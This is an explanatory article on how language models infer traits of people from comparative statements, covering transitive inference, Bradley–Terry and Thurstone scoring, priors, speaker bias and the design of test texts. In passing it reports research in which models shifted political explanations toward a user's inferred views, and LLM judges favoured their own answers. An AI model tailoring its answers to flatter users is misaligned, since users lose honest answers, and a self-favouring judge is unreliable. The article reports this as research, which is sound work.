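# How language models infer traits of people from comparative statements, and how to test for it

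## What it means to infer a trait from a comparison

People often describe one another by comparison, and many of these descriptions now reach large language models. These are the programs behind chat assistants, and they write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Suppose a user sends an assistant this message: "I have to plan who moves to the new billing system first. Priya learns software faster than Tom, Tom learns it faster than Marek, and Priya is faster than me." What could a model conclude about Priya, Tom, Marek and the user?

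Priya is the fastest. Marek is slower than Tom, who is slower than Priya, so Marek is also slower than Priya, although the user never compared those two directly. The user is slower than Priya too, but no statement compares the user with Tom or Marek. Of the six pairs among the four people, the user stated three, one more follows from those, and two remain undecided. Three complete orderings fit the message, with the user second, third or last.

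In this example, speed at learning software is a latent trait, a property that nobody observes directly and a reader has to estimate from evidence. Trustworthiness and social status are also latent traits. Each of the user's three comparisons is a relational cue, text that places one person above or below another on some trait. A latent score is a number that places a person on the scale of one trait. The message contains only cues, so anyone who wants scores has to compute them. One way is to use the Bradley–Terry model, which *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes as estimating all the scores jointly, whereas a simpler method would count wins.

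There is some evidence that people do something similar. In *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning*, Kumaran, Banino and colleagues (2016) had volunteers learn who held more power in two fictitious companies of nine people each. The volunteers saw two neighbours in the hierarchy at a time, guessed which had more power, and learned whether they were right. A statistical model that treats each person's power as a hidden quantity, and tracks the uncertainty in its estimates, matched their choices better than a scheme based on chess ratings. After every trial, the better model revises its estimates for all nine people, while the chess-style scheme revises only those for the two shown. In the billing example, a reader who revises estimates as the better model does would think more highly of Priya after learning that Tom outpaces almost everyone in the company, even if told nothing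 new about her.

Scores can show both rank, meaning who is above whom, and interval, meaning by how much. Heights of 190, 189 and 150 centimetres have the same ranks as heights of 190, 170 and 150, but very different intervals. "Faster than" conveys only rank, while "much faster than" or "she beat him nine times out of ten" also gives a rough idea of the interval.

### Tokens, layers and activations

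A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. In "Tom learns it faster than Marek", the vector for "Marek" in later layers can therefore reflect the words before the name. The vectors computed at each layer are called activations. The model uses the last token's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats the process.

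In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models short lists of facts, such as that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear. Zhou recorded the activations at the end of a question about Alice and at the end of a question about Bob, then subtracted one set from the other. The difference shows how switching the question changes the activations. A researcher can add this difference to the model's activations on a new text and see whether the answer changes.

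Activations belong to one reading of one text. The weights are more permanent. They are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how each layer computes. In-weights knowledge is what a model learned in training. The prompt is the text the model receives before it replies, including earlier turns of the conversation and any saved notes about the user. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two comparisons. Most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters, though they have probably never compared the two. Told that Leo is taller than Max, Owen taller than Zoe and Max taller than Owen, they may have to work out step by step that Leo is taller than Zoe. A model can compare windmills and toasters using its weights. To compare Leo with Zoe, or Priya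 with Marek, it has only the prompt, unless the names themselves bring associations with them.

### Transitive inference and symbolic distance

If Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Alice is taller than Carol. Concluding that A exceeds C because A exceeds B and B exceeds C is called transitive inference. It always works for height, but many of the cues people use are weaker. For example, Ana can beat Ben at chess and Ben can beat Carl, but Carl can still beat Ana. It is reasonable to infer from the first two results that Ana is a stronger player than Carl, but that may be wrong.

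Symbolic distance is the number of steps between two people in the order. Alice is one step from Bob and two steps from Carol. The symbolic distance effect is better performance on pairs that are further apart. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) describe the usual pattern in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, where accuracy rises with each step, from neighbours to the two ends of the list. Performance can also fall as distance grows, which is called the reverse symbolic distance effect.

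Psychologists care about the direction because it distinguishes between two explanations of the same success. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes both. If a subject works through the learned pairs one by one until they connect, distant pairs require more links, which gives more chances for error. If the subject has already arranged the items along a mental line, distant items are the easiest to tell apart.

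Three people are too few for a good test. Alice appears only as the taller of a pair and Carol only as the shorter, so "pick whoever was never the shorter one" gives the right answer without any inference. Adding Dan, who is shorter than Carol, and Erin, who is shorter than Dan, allows a question about Bob and Dan that this rule can't answer, because each of them appears once as taller and once as shorter. They are the only two people in the row who are not next to each other and not at an end. Longer rows do not help if the questions are still about the ends. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses rows of up to 1,024 named people, asks about the first and the last, and acknowledges that a single statement can be enough to answer. The billing message has the same flaw, because Priya is never the slower one and Marek is never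 the faster.

### Three accounts of a correct answer

Suppose the user asks who learns faster, Priya or Marek, and the model answers "Priya". At least three processes could have produced that answer, and they would lead to different answers about pairs that the user never compared.

On the stored-score account, the model builds up a latent score for each person before the question arrives, then answers by comparing two scores. A pair that was never directly compared is then no harder than one that was, and is often easier. Russin and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer for two people d steps apart as Φ(d/σ), where σ is the noise in reading off the scores and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. With σ at 3, the value they use for illustration, accuracy is about 63 percent for neighbours, 75 percent at two steps and 98 percent at six. This rise in accuracy with distance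 is called the symbolic distance effect, and *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports it in small networks that learned an order in their weights.

Scores can also rank two people whose order doesn't follow logically from the statements. Tom ranks above the user in two of the three orderings that fit the message, and the user ranks above Marek in two of the three. If the orderings are equally likely, it is sensible to score the user between Tom and Marek. A model with such scores should tend to rank Tom above the user, even though no chain of statements connects them.

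The spacing of stored scores calls for more caution than their order. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, analysed an idealised network that learns only which of two neighbouring items ranks higher. An item's score is the position of its vector along one fixed direction. Training of this kind usually penalises large numbers, and Singh argues that the penalty is smallest when the items lie on a straight line with equal gaps, provided every item appears in equally many comparisons. The two end items appear in fewer, and can drift outwards. Both the even gaps and the stretched ends would come from the training procedure, so a wide gap between two people in a model's activations need not mean that the text implied a large difference between them.

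On the look-up account, the statements stay in the prompt as separate facts, and the model goes back to the relevant one to answer a question, without using scores. Zhou's experiments support the retrieval part of this account. The activations after a question depend mainly on whether the relevant fact came first, second or third in the list, and the model then reads the answer from that fact. But each of Zhou's questions needs only one fact. To rank Priya above Marek, the model has to find the statement about Priya and Tom, then the one about Tom and Marek, and combine them.

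If the model instead follows the chain of statements, it should be less accurate on uncompared pairs that are further apart. Russin and colleagues describe a procedure that starts at one of the two people, picks a direction at random and moves along the row one statement at a time until it meets the other person or reaches the end. Either outcome shows how the two people are ordered. In a row of nine, this takes an average of 2.5 steps for people two apart and 3.5 for people six apart, so a model that can take only a few steps before guessing will make more errors on distant pairs. Accuracy did fall with distance for 15 of the 18 language models that they tested on invented rows of names ordered by height. Letting the model write out intermediate steps should help most on distant pairs. Deleting the statement about Tom and Marek should stop the model from inferring how Priya and Marek compare.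 No chain of statements connects Tom and the user, so the model should decline to compare them or guess evenly.

The third possibility, the wording account, is that the answer depends on features of the text that are irrelevant to the order. The model may choose the person named first more often, treat "faster" differently from "slower", or follow a stereotype attached to a name or a job. These habits can produce many correct answers by luck. If this account is right, the answer for an uncompared pair should change when someone swaps the names, or rewrites "Tom is faster than Marek" as "Marek is slower than Tom", even though the facts stay the same. The distance between the two people in the row should matter little, provided neither is at an end.

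Models do show such habits. When Jiang and Zhai kept the order of people fixed and changed only the wording, from "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right", the accuracy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, dropped from 93 to 71 percent. The newer GPT-5.4 answered almost perfectly on front-and-behind rows of up to 1,024 people when it could reason at length first, so sensitivity to wording in quick answers may not persist when models reason longer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with knowledge stored in a model's weights. They asked models for quantities such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately asked which river was longer. The choice often contradicted the model's own figures, and the order in which the question named the rivers influenced the choice more than any other surface cue.

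The effect of stereotypes is harder to predict. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about people described by race together with gender or economic status. When the text settled the answer, accuracy still varied with whether that answer fitted a stereotype. The models were slightly more accurate on stereotypical answers in the questions about race and economic status, but five of the six were more accurate on non-stereotypical answers in the questions about race and gender. When the text didn't settle the answer, they mostly chose "unknown". A model may still favour one answer without saying so, so "I can't tell" is weak evidence against a stored score for an undecided pair such as Tom and the user.

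The three accounts can all be true of one model. Russin and colleagues argue that both people and networks use stored ranks for familiar items and step-by-step look-up for new ones, and that the two methods compete when a text contradicts what the reader already believes. They also accept that a model could build ranks from a prompt as it reads, though they expect look-up to need less computation. So the useful question is which accounts apply to a particular model, given a particular pair and prompt.

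### The user and the people the user describes

The billing message has two kinds of target, the user who typed it and the third parties it describes, who take no part in the conversation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, use the broader term "non-user" for anyone who does not operate an assistant but becomes involved through information about them, nearby sensors, or the assistant's actions. There is little research on third parties like those in the message. Across 58 studies, Chen and colleagues coded 123 roles that additional people played, and only eight belonged to people who were involved through a user's information.

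The model also has different evidence about the two people. It has only one sentence about Marek, from a colleague who may be unfair to him. It can judge the user from "Priya is faster than me", which may be modesty, and from everything else the user has typed, including vocabulary and spelling. Kumaran and colleagues set up a similar contrast by placing each volunteer in one company and a close friend of the volunteer in the other. Volunteers learned the two hierarchies about equally well, but brain scans tied activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, specifically to revising beliefs about their own company. Similarly, equal accuracy about the user and another person would not show that a language model handles both in the same way.

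Inferences about the user and about Marek raise different privacy concerns because the user chose to send the message, while Marek did not and may never learn that an assistant has a low estimate of him. Flattery depends on the estimate of the user, because the user reads the reply. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that models' political explanations moved towards a user's views only when the models could infer those views accurately.

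## Computing scores from comparisons

Before testing whether a language model has placed people on a scale, a researcher needs to know what scale the text supports. Statistical models of paired comparison assign each person a latent score and treat each statement as a noisy measurement of the difference between two people's scores. The score estimated from a text's statements is called the reference score. A researcher can compare the language model's answers with it, or use it as the target for a probe, a small model that learns to predict a property from activations.

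### Normal noise and logistic noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several days will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression, that impressions of one sample vary around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions follow a bell curve, the chance of placing i above j is

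P(i above j) = Φ( (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ) )

Here Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the typical values, σᵢ and σⱼ measure how much the impressions of each sample vary, and Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given value. The correlation r allows for the observer's mood, since an observer who feels generous may think better of both samples at once.

With a separate r for every pair, there are always more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all impressions vary equally and that the two impressions in a comparison are independent. In units of the common σ, the gap between two people is then 1.414 times x, where x is the point on the standard bell curve at which the area to the left equals the observed share of judgments. If 75 percent of statements place Ana above Ben, x is 0.674 and the gap is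 0.95.

Assuming equal variation can hide real differences. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C, where impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. Observers would prefer B to A 71 percent of the time and C to B 71 percent of the time, even though the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Similarly, a colleague who is fast one day and slow the next needs a bigger lead in typical speed to come out ahead as often as a steady worker does.

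In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model that swaps the bell curve for the logistic curve:

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the late 1920s, which predates Bradley and Terry's. The gap sᵢ − sⱼ is the natural logarithm of the odds that i comes out above j. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1.10 means three to one, and a gap of 2.20 means nine to one. Adding gaps therefore multiplies odds. If Ana is three to one against Ben, and Ben is three to one against Chloe, then Ana is nine to one against Chloe.

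The choice between the two curves seldom matters much. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that both give very similar results, and prefers the logistic one because it has more extensions. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, objects that a curve chosen in advance may be wrong, and instead estimates its shape along with the scores. This improved predictions for football, baseball and tennis, where there are many matches. A dozen sentences about colleagues are far too few to estimate a curve from, so the Bradley–Terry model is the sensible default there.

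To fit the model, an analyst looks for the scores that would make the actual statements most probable. Let cᵢⱼ be the number of statements that place i above j. If the statements are independent, their joint probability, called the likelihood, is the product of P(i above j) raised to the power cᵢⱼ over every ordered pair of people. It is easier to work with the logarithm:

log L = Σ cᵢⱼ log P(i above j)

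This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to everyone's score leaves the likelihood unchanged. The analyst therefore has to set the zero point by convention. The two common choices are to make all the scores sum to zero or to set one person's score to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

A solution is easy to check by hand. Hamilton and colleagues show that, at the best-fitting scores, each person's expected number of wins under the model equals the number of comparisons that person actually won.

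### Five colleagues

Suppose twelve statements compare how quickly five colleagues work. Ana is faster than Ben in three of the four statements comparing them, and Ben is faster than Chloe in three of the four comparing them. Eve and Ana are each faster in one of the two statements comparing them, as are Dan and Chloe.

A three-to-one split means a score difference of 1.10, so Ana is 1.10 above Ben, and Ben is 1.10 above Chloe. An even split means equal scores, so Eve's score equals Ana's and Dan's equals Chloe's. Making the scores sum to zero gives Ana and Eve +1.10, Ben 0, and Chloe and Dan −1.10. As a check, Ana comes out ahead four times, three against Ben and one against Eve, which matches the expected number under the model, 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

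Nobody compared Eve with Dan, and each has one win and one loss, so they tie on a count of wins. Eve's score in the model is 2.20 higher than Dan's because she split her two comparisons with a strong colleague, while he split his with a weak one. That gap corresponds to a probability of 0.9 that Eve would win a comparison with Dan. Thurstone's Case V gives almost the same probability, 0.91.

Even a rough calculation shows that the evidence for that 0.9 is weak. For two people compared directly, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of statements about the pair and p is the fitted probability. This formula is only approximate with so few statements. The statements form a single chain from Eve through Ana, Ben and Chloe to Dan, so the variances add up along it: 2 + 1.33 + 1.33 + 2 = 6.67. The standard error of the gap is the square root of that, about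 2.6, which is larger than the gap itself. A 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −2.9 to 7.3, which corresponds to a 5 to 99.9 percent chance that Eve comes out above Dan.

If the proportions stayed the same, the text would need between five and six times as many statements for the gap to be twice its standard error. Extra statements about Eve and Ana, or about Dan and Chloe, would help most, since those two links contribute the most uncertainty. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) analyses the preferences of 303 Viennese students among six universities, with roughly 300 answers for nearly every pair. Even with that many answers, the gap between St. Gallen and Milan was 0.085, only about twice its standard error of 0.043.

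Cattelan's students could also answer that they had no preference, much as a speaker might say that Ana and Eve are equally quick. A simple method counts a tie as half a win for each side, which gave London a 66 percent chance of being preferred to Paris. A fuller model adds a threshold, so that two options count as tied when their impressions are close enough. This model gave 61 percent for London, 28 percent for Paris and 11 percent for no preference. More thresholds can separate "quicker" from "much quicker", once a researcher has decided how strongly each phrase should count.

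### Separate groups and unbeaten people

If we delete the four statements comparing Ben and Chloe, the remaining statements still link Eve, Ana and Ben, and they still link Chloe and Dan, but nothing links the two groups. Adding 10 to the scores of both Chloe and Dan would not change the probability of any remaining statement. We can therefore compare scores within each group but not between the groups. Cattelan makes the same point about two studies of drinks, which researchers can combine only if at least one drink appears in both.

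Another problem is that someone who wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score. If every statement about Ana places her on top, raising her score always increases the likelihood, so a score of 3 fits better than 2, and 4 fits better still. According to Fang and colleagues, finite scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the people into two groups, someone in each group beats someone in the other at least once.

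Most short texts fail that condition. The billing message contains three statements and no reversals, so its best-fitting gaps are all infinite. The five-colleague example barely passes. If one of Eve's two statements had gone the other way, her record against Ana would have been 2–0 or 0–2, and her score would have been infinitely high or low. Bradley describes a case in which two products always beat two others. The gap between the two groups is infinite, but the comparisons inside each group still give finite odds.

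### Adding a prior

The usual solution is a prior, a probability distribution over scores chosen before reading the statements. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, give every score a normal prior centred on zero. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood produces the posterior, the distribution over scores given the statements. The prior makes very large scores improbable, so the estimated score stays finite even for someone who never loses.

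With a standard normal prior (standard deviation 1), large differences between people are unlikely before any statement is read. In about two-thirds of pairs, the person with the higher score would win at most 80 percent of comparisons. If the text then contains one statement, that Ana is quicker than Ben, numerical integration gives posterior means of +0.363 for Ana and −0.363 for Ben. The posterior peaks at scores slightly closer together, ±0.337. The chance that a second, independent statement would also favour Ana rises from 50 to 64 percent. After ten such statements and no reversals, the peak reaches only ±1.06.

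The prior changes the five-colleague example considerably.

| Person | Times ahead | Score without a prior | Most probable score with a standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 6 | +1.10 | +0.43 |
| Eve | 1 of 2 | +1.10 | +0.14 |
| Ben | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 1 of 2 | −1.10 | −0.14 |
| Chloe | 2 of 6 | −1.10 | −0.43 |

Eve no longer ties with Ana, because two statements are not enough to move her score far from zero. Her chance of coming out above Dan falls from 0.90 to 0.57, and doubling the prior's standard deviation to 2 raises it to 0.72. Eve stays above Dan throughout, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of prior, which the text does not settle. Anyone comparing a language model with reference scores should therefore state the prior, try more than one, and give more weight to agreement about order than about distances.

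With standard normal priors, the people in the billing message also get finite scores. The most probable values are +0.64 for Priya, +0.04 for Tom, −0.28 for the user and −0.39 for Marek. The user falls between Tom and Marek, which is consistent with the earlier count of the three possible orderings.

A prior can also hide the fact that no statements connect two people. If a text says only that Ana ranks above Ben and that Chloe ranks above Dan, the model gives Ana and Chloe the same score, +0.36, but only because the prior centres both pairs on zero. Researchers should check which people the statements connect before fitting the model, since software with a prior will return a number for every pair, connected or not.

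### Cycles and more than one trait

A single scale cannot represent circular comparisons. Suppose Ana ranks above Ben in three of the four statements comparing them, Ben ranks above Chloe in three of four, and Chloe ranks above Ana in three of four. Each person then ranks higher in four of eight statements, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three a score of zero and predicts an even split for every pair, when the observed split is 75 to 25.

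Bradley describes a test for this kind of misfit, which compares the fitted model with one that gives each pair its own free probability. Here the test statistic is 3.14, below the usual threshold of 3.84 for rejecting the model at the 5 percent level, so even this neat cycle could plausibly be noise. The example with five colleagues can't be tested this way. Its statements cover four pairs and the model has four gaps to adjust, so the model can match any four proportions exactly. A test needs at least one closed loop of comparisons, which could be created by adding statements that compare Ana directly with Chloe.

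Cattelan notes that cycles also arise when the things compared have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. Ana may be quicker than Ben at learning software, Ben quicker than Chloe at paperwork, and Chloe quicker than Ana on the telephone. If every statement just reads "quicker", these three sensible judgments seem to contradict each other.

The natural remedy is to compute a separate score for each trait. Bradley describes a model that does this and adds a parameter for how strongly judgments on two traits are associated. This parameter would capture a tendency to call the same person both quicker and more reliable. Cattelan reviews another model that places each item on a plane instead of a line, but it does not produce a single ranking of all the items. Both models need more data. Twelve statements spread evenly over three traits leave four per trait, just enough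 to link five people in a chain. With only one statement per link, every estimated gap would be infinite without a prior. A text meant for testing should name the trait in every statement so that it is clear which trait is being compared.

### Speakers as judges

The basic model treats all statements alike, whoever makes them. Thurstone considered it reasonable to pool many people's judgments as long as they do not fall into camps that like or dislike particular features of what they judge. Bradley gives an example of such a split, in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. The first taster preferred the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second taster preferred it in seven. Both tasters had clear preferences, but their pooled results show no significant difference between the diets. The statistic for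 the pooled difference is about 1.1, where 6.0 would be significant, while the statistic for disagreement between the tasters is 8.5.

Speakers can differ in how reliable they are. One model, which *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses as a baseline, multiplies the gap by a consistency parameter γᵤ for each judge u:

P(u places i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

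A judge with γᵤ near zero chooses almost at random, and that judge's statements barely affect the scores. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that many extensions of the basic model have no such parameter. They allow for differences in taste but treat every comparison as equally reliable. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites a finding that ignoring differences between judges can bias the estimates and make their confidence intervals too narrow.

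A perfectly consistent judge can still hold a minority view. In Cattelan's data, students who knew Italian well rated Milan 1.0 higher than other students did, which is about the gap between the most and least popular universities. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) accounts for such differences by estimating a consensus score for each item and each judge's departures from it. Applied to people discussed in a conversation, this method would separate "Marek's colleagues find him slow" from "this user finds him slow". However, it requires several speakers, and a chat with an assistant usually has only one.

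Repeated claims need care for the same reason. If a user complains four times that Marek is slower than Tom, a model that treats the complaints as four independent observations will overestimate the gap and underestimate its standard error. Counting a speaker's repeated claim only once is crude but usually more accurate.

Judges with a stake in the answer are the hardest to model, especially when they compare themselves with others. In *The better-than-average effect in comparative self-evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2020) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants to study people's tendency to consider themselves superior to their average peer. The strength of that tendency may differ when the comparison is with a specific person, as in "I'm quicker than Ben". Speakers can also be modest. The model can allow for both tendencies by adding a term b to the speaker's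 own score whenever the speaker is one of the people compared, with b positive for self-promotion and negative for modesty.

A text by a single author is not enough to estimate b, because raising the speaker's true score by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves every probability the same. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that the same problem arises for any fixed feature of the items compared. Their judges were language models, some of which favoured elaborate answers over terse ones. Across 48 sets of verdicts, the data contained no information about how much of an answer's apparent quality was real and how much came from elaboration, so researchers could not estimate the preference from the verdicts and subtract it, as they had hoped to do. Using 26 times as many comparisons added no information about this split.

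A prior will still produce an answer, but the prior then determines what that answer is. In Xu and colleagues' model, the correction treats any part of apparent quality that correlates with elaboration as bias. This improved the rankings when elaborate answers were no better than terse ones, but made them worse when quality and elaboration were sufficiently correlated. Automatically discounting self-praise has the same weakness, because it corrects for speakers who exaggerate but underrates one who really is the quickest.

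Prejudice shared by all the speakers is just as hard to remove. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of hiring evaluators who, when comparing a man with a woman, more often judge the man to be the better candidate. If they all do so to the same degree, the bias becomes part of every man's score, and no number of additional comparisons from the same evaluators will expose it.

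Statements from other people make it possible to separate a person's true lead from b. Suppose Ana made all four statements comparing her with Ben, and placed herself on top in three. The gap of 1.10 is then her true lead plus b. If four statements by other colleagues split evenly, her true lead is zero and b is 1.10. Pooling all eight would give a gap of 0.51, which matches neither Ana's statements nor her colleagues'. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this logic to measure whether language models favour their own writing. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to a rival's 52.3 percent of the time, while a panel of three other models preferred those same answers 54.5 percent of the time. If anything, Qwen underrated its own answers, although the 52.3 percent alone would suggest mild favouritism. By the same measure, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B strongly favoured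 its own answers.

*K-Bench* (2026) applies a similar correction to ratings. It takes the difference between a judge's rating of itself and its ratings of everyone else, then subtracts the same difference calculated from the other judges' ratings. This removes the effects of the judge's general strictness and real quality. It works only if the other judges are disinterested, so it doesn't work for colleagues competing for the same promotion.

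A researcher testing a language model on a user's self-comparisons therefore needs at least two reference scores, one calculated by taking the statements at face value and one by discounting them. If the model discounts boasting, its scores will differ from the first reference score, but that does not make them wrong.

### No absolute level

Even perfect comparisons from honest judges can't determine the zero point of the scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention. Cattelan illustrates this with two people who give identical preferences for a set of drinks, although one likes them all and the other dislikes them all. Finding the true zero requires either a different kind of question or an added assumption.

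The unit is also conventional, because it depends on how noisy the judgments are. If the speakers in one conversation are twice as consistent as those in another, the fitted gaps will be twice as large even when the people they describe are identical. A score of +1.10 in one conversation is therefore comparable with +1.10 in another only if the conversations describe some of the same people and their speakers are about equally consistent.

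Marek has the lowest score of the four, −0.39, but all four could be exceptional learners. To judge how fast he learns in absolute terms, a reader needs information from outside the comparisons, such as how many days Tom took to learn the last system. If an assistant concludes that Marek is a slow learner, it has added something to the user's three comparisons, perhaps an assumption about what a typical team is like.

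## Writing test texts and checking the model's answers

The Bradley–Terry model treats "Tom is faster than Marek" as one win for Tom over Marek. People often infer more than that from a comparison, and a language model trained on their writing may do the same. A researcher therefore has to know what each sentence in the test text conveys before comparing the language model's answers with a reference score.

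### What a comparison conveys

"Ana is taller than Ben" does not imply that Ana is tall, since she could be 150 centimetres and Ben 145. Linguists commonly explain the difference with a threshold. "Ana is tall" means that her height exceeds some value θ, which is higher for a professional basketball player than for a three-year-old. "Taller than" compares two heights directly, so it doesn't depend on θ.

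Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, measured where people place θ. Participants read about a game in which players' strengths average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, then moved a slider to show the threshold they took from sentences such as "Jack is very strong". Thirty people judged sentences like that one, and another thirty judged versions such as "very strong for a beginner". OpenAI's code-davinci-002 produced thresholds much like people's for "strong" and "very strong", but its thresholds for "weak" and "not strong" showed no significant similarity to theirs. That model is long obsolete, but a test that used only positive words would have missed its main fault.

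The wording of a comparison can also imply how much of a trait people have. "Priya is even better than Tom" presupposes that Tom is already good, which a Bradley–Terry score ignores. "Marek is lazier than Tom" tends to suggest that neither man works hard, whereas "Marek is shorter than Tom" suggests nothing about how tall they are. "Tom is no faster than Marek" allows for a tie. Plain word pairs such as "faster" and "slower" avoid most of these problems.

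To test how the language model treats modesty and boasting, a researcher can write two versions of the text that differ only in whether the user or a colleague makes the claim about the user. The difference between the user's scores in the two versions measures how much the model discounts what people say about themselves.

### Judging players by their opponents

In *Ping Pong in Church*, Gerstenberg and Goodman (2012) studied how people infer ability from a few results. They showed 30 people the results of 20 table-tennis tournaments, each with three matches, and asked how strong one player was. Eight tournaments were singles and twelve were doubles. Later studies used tug-of-war instead, so researchers often call this task the Bayesian tug-of-war.

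Gerstenberg and Goodman compared the answers with a short probabilistic program, which makes random choices and can infer the likely causes of results. In the program, each player has a fixed strength, drawn from a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. In any match, each player has a 10 percent chance of being lazy and playing at half strength. A team's strength is the sum of its players' strengths in that match, and the stronger team wins. A strong player can therefore lose to a weaker one only by being lazy.

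The program's estimates correlated at 0.98 with people's average judgments, and the median correlation with a single person's judgments was 0.92. People gave a player more credit for beating someone who then beat two others than for beating someone who then lost twice. The player has one win and no losses in both cases, so a count of wins cannot explain the difference. In a second experiment, a commentator revealed that a player had been lazy in a particular match. If the lazy player lost, that is a reason to rate the winner lower.

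The table compares people's judgments of the player Ana with her most probable Bradley–Terry scores for the same four sets of results.

| Results | Ana's score, prior standard deviation 1 | Ana's score, prior standard deviation 2 | People's judgment of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana beats Ben, Chloe and Dan once each | +0.78 | +1.47 | Strongest |
| Ana beats Ben three times | +0.65 | +1.13 | In between |
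| Ana beats Ben, who beats Chloe and Dan | +0.45 | +1.25 | In between |
| Ana beats Ben, who loses to Chloe and Dan | +0.26 | +0.49 | Weakest |

The two middle rows swap when the prior widens. Under the narrow prior, players are close in ability and luck decides many matches, so repeated wins over Ben are informative. Under the wide prior, upsets are rarer, and Ben's wins over other people are better evidence about Ana. The table-tennis program also ranks the case in which Ben beats others slightly higher. People rated the two cases about equally, at 27.8 for the three wins over Ben and 26.2 for the single win, on a scale from −50 to 50. A language model can therefore reasonably rank these two cases either way, but it should separate the top and bottom rows.

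### Language models on the same task

In early work, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, used a language model only to translate sentences about tug-of-war matches into lines of a probabilistic program. The program did the inference, and the researchers had to supply its basic assumptions about strength and laziness.

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had the language model write those assumptions too. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, first translated the match results and the questions into code. It then described the background knowledge that seemed relevant, listed which quantities depended on which, and wrote a complete program. The researchers ran the program many times and kept only the runs that reproduced the reported results, which gave a range of plausible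 answers. For comparison, the same language model answered the questions directly, and again after reasoning step by step.

The test texts described tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, with gender-neutral names assigned at random. Each text came with eight questions: three about athletes' lasting strength, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in one match, and two about who would win a future match. In the first experiment, 78 people read texts that explained how strength and effort produce results. In the second, 80 people read briefer versions and had to fill in those connections themselves. The third added comments from other participants, such as that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle, and 20 people judged the results.

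Across the experiments, the programs' answers matched people's answers about as closely as people's answers matched each other. The language model's own answers were generally less similar to people's, especially in the third experiment, although the two approaches did about equally well on biathlon. Wong and colleagues noticed that the language model often gave too much weight to a single surprising result. In one canoeing text, teams with athlete A usually beat teams with athlete C, but lost once. People judged C weaker than average. The language model rated C as particularly strong, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and predicted that C's team would beat A's.

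The same language model wrote the programs, so it evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it consistently when answering alone. The evidence for overreaction is tentative because it comes from inspecting examples, and the human judgments were noisy. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to do better. Their result is mainly useful for identifying a specific failure to test for.

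### Building the texts

The five-colleague example from the previous section makes a good template because Eve and Dan have equal records against unequal opponents. A researcher can replace the names with invented ones, such as Brell, Tovin, Masko, Ulda and Wenk, and state the trait in every comparison, as in "Brell learns new software faster than Tovin." Because a language model may associate even invented names with quickness or slowness, the researcher can rotate them through the positions. Five versions of the text are enough to put each name in each position once.

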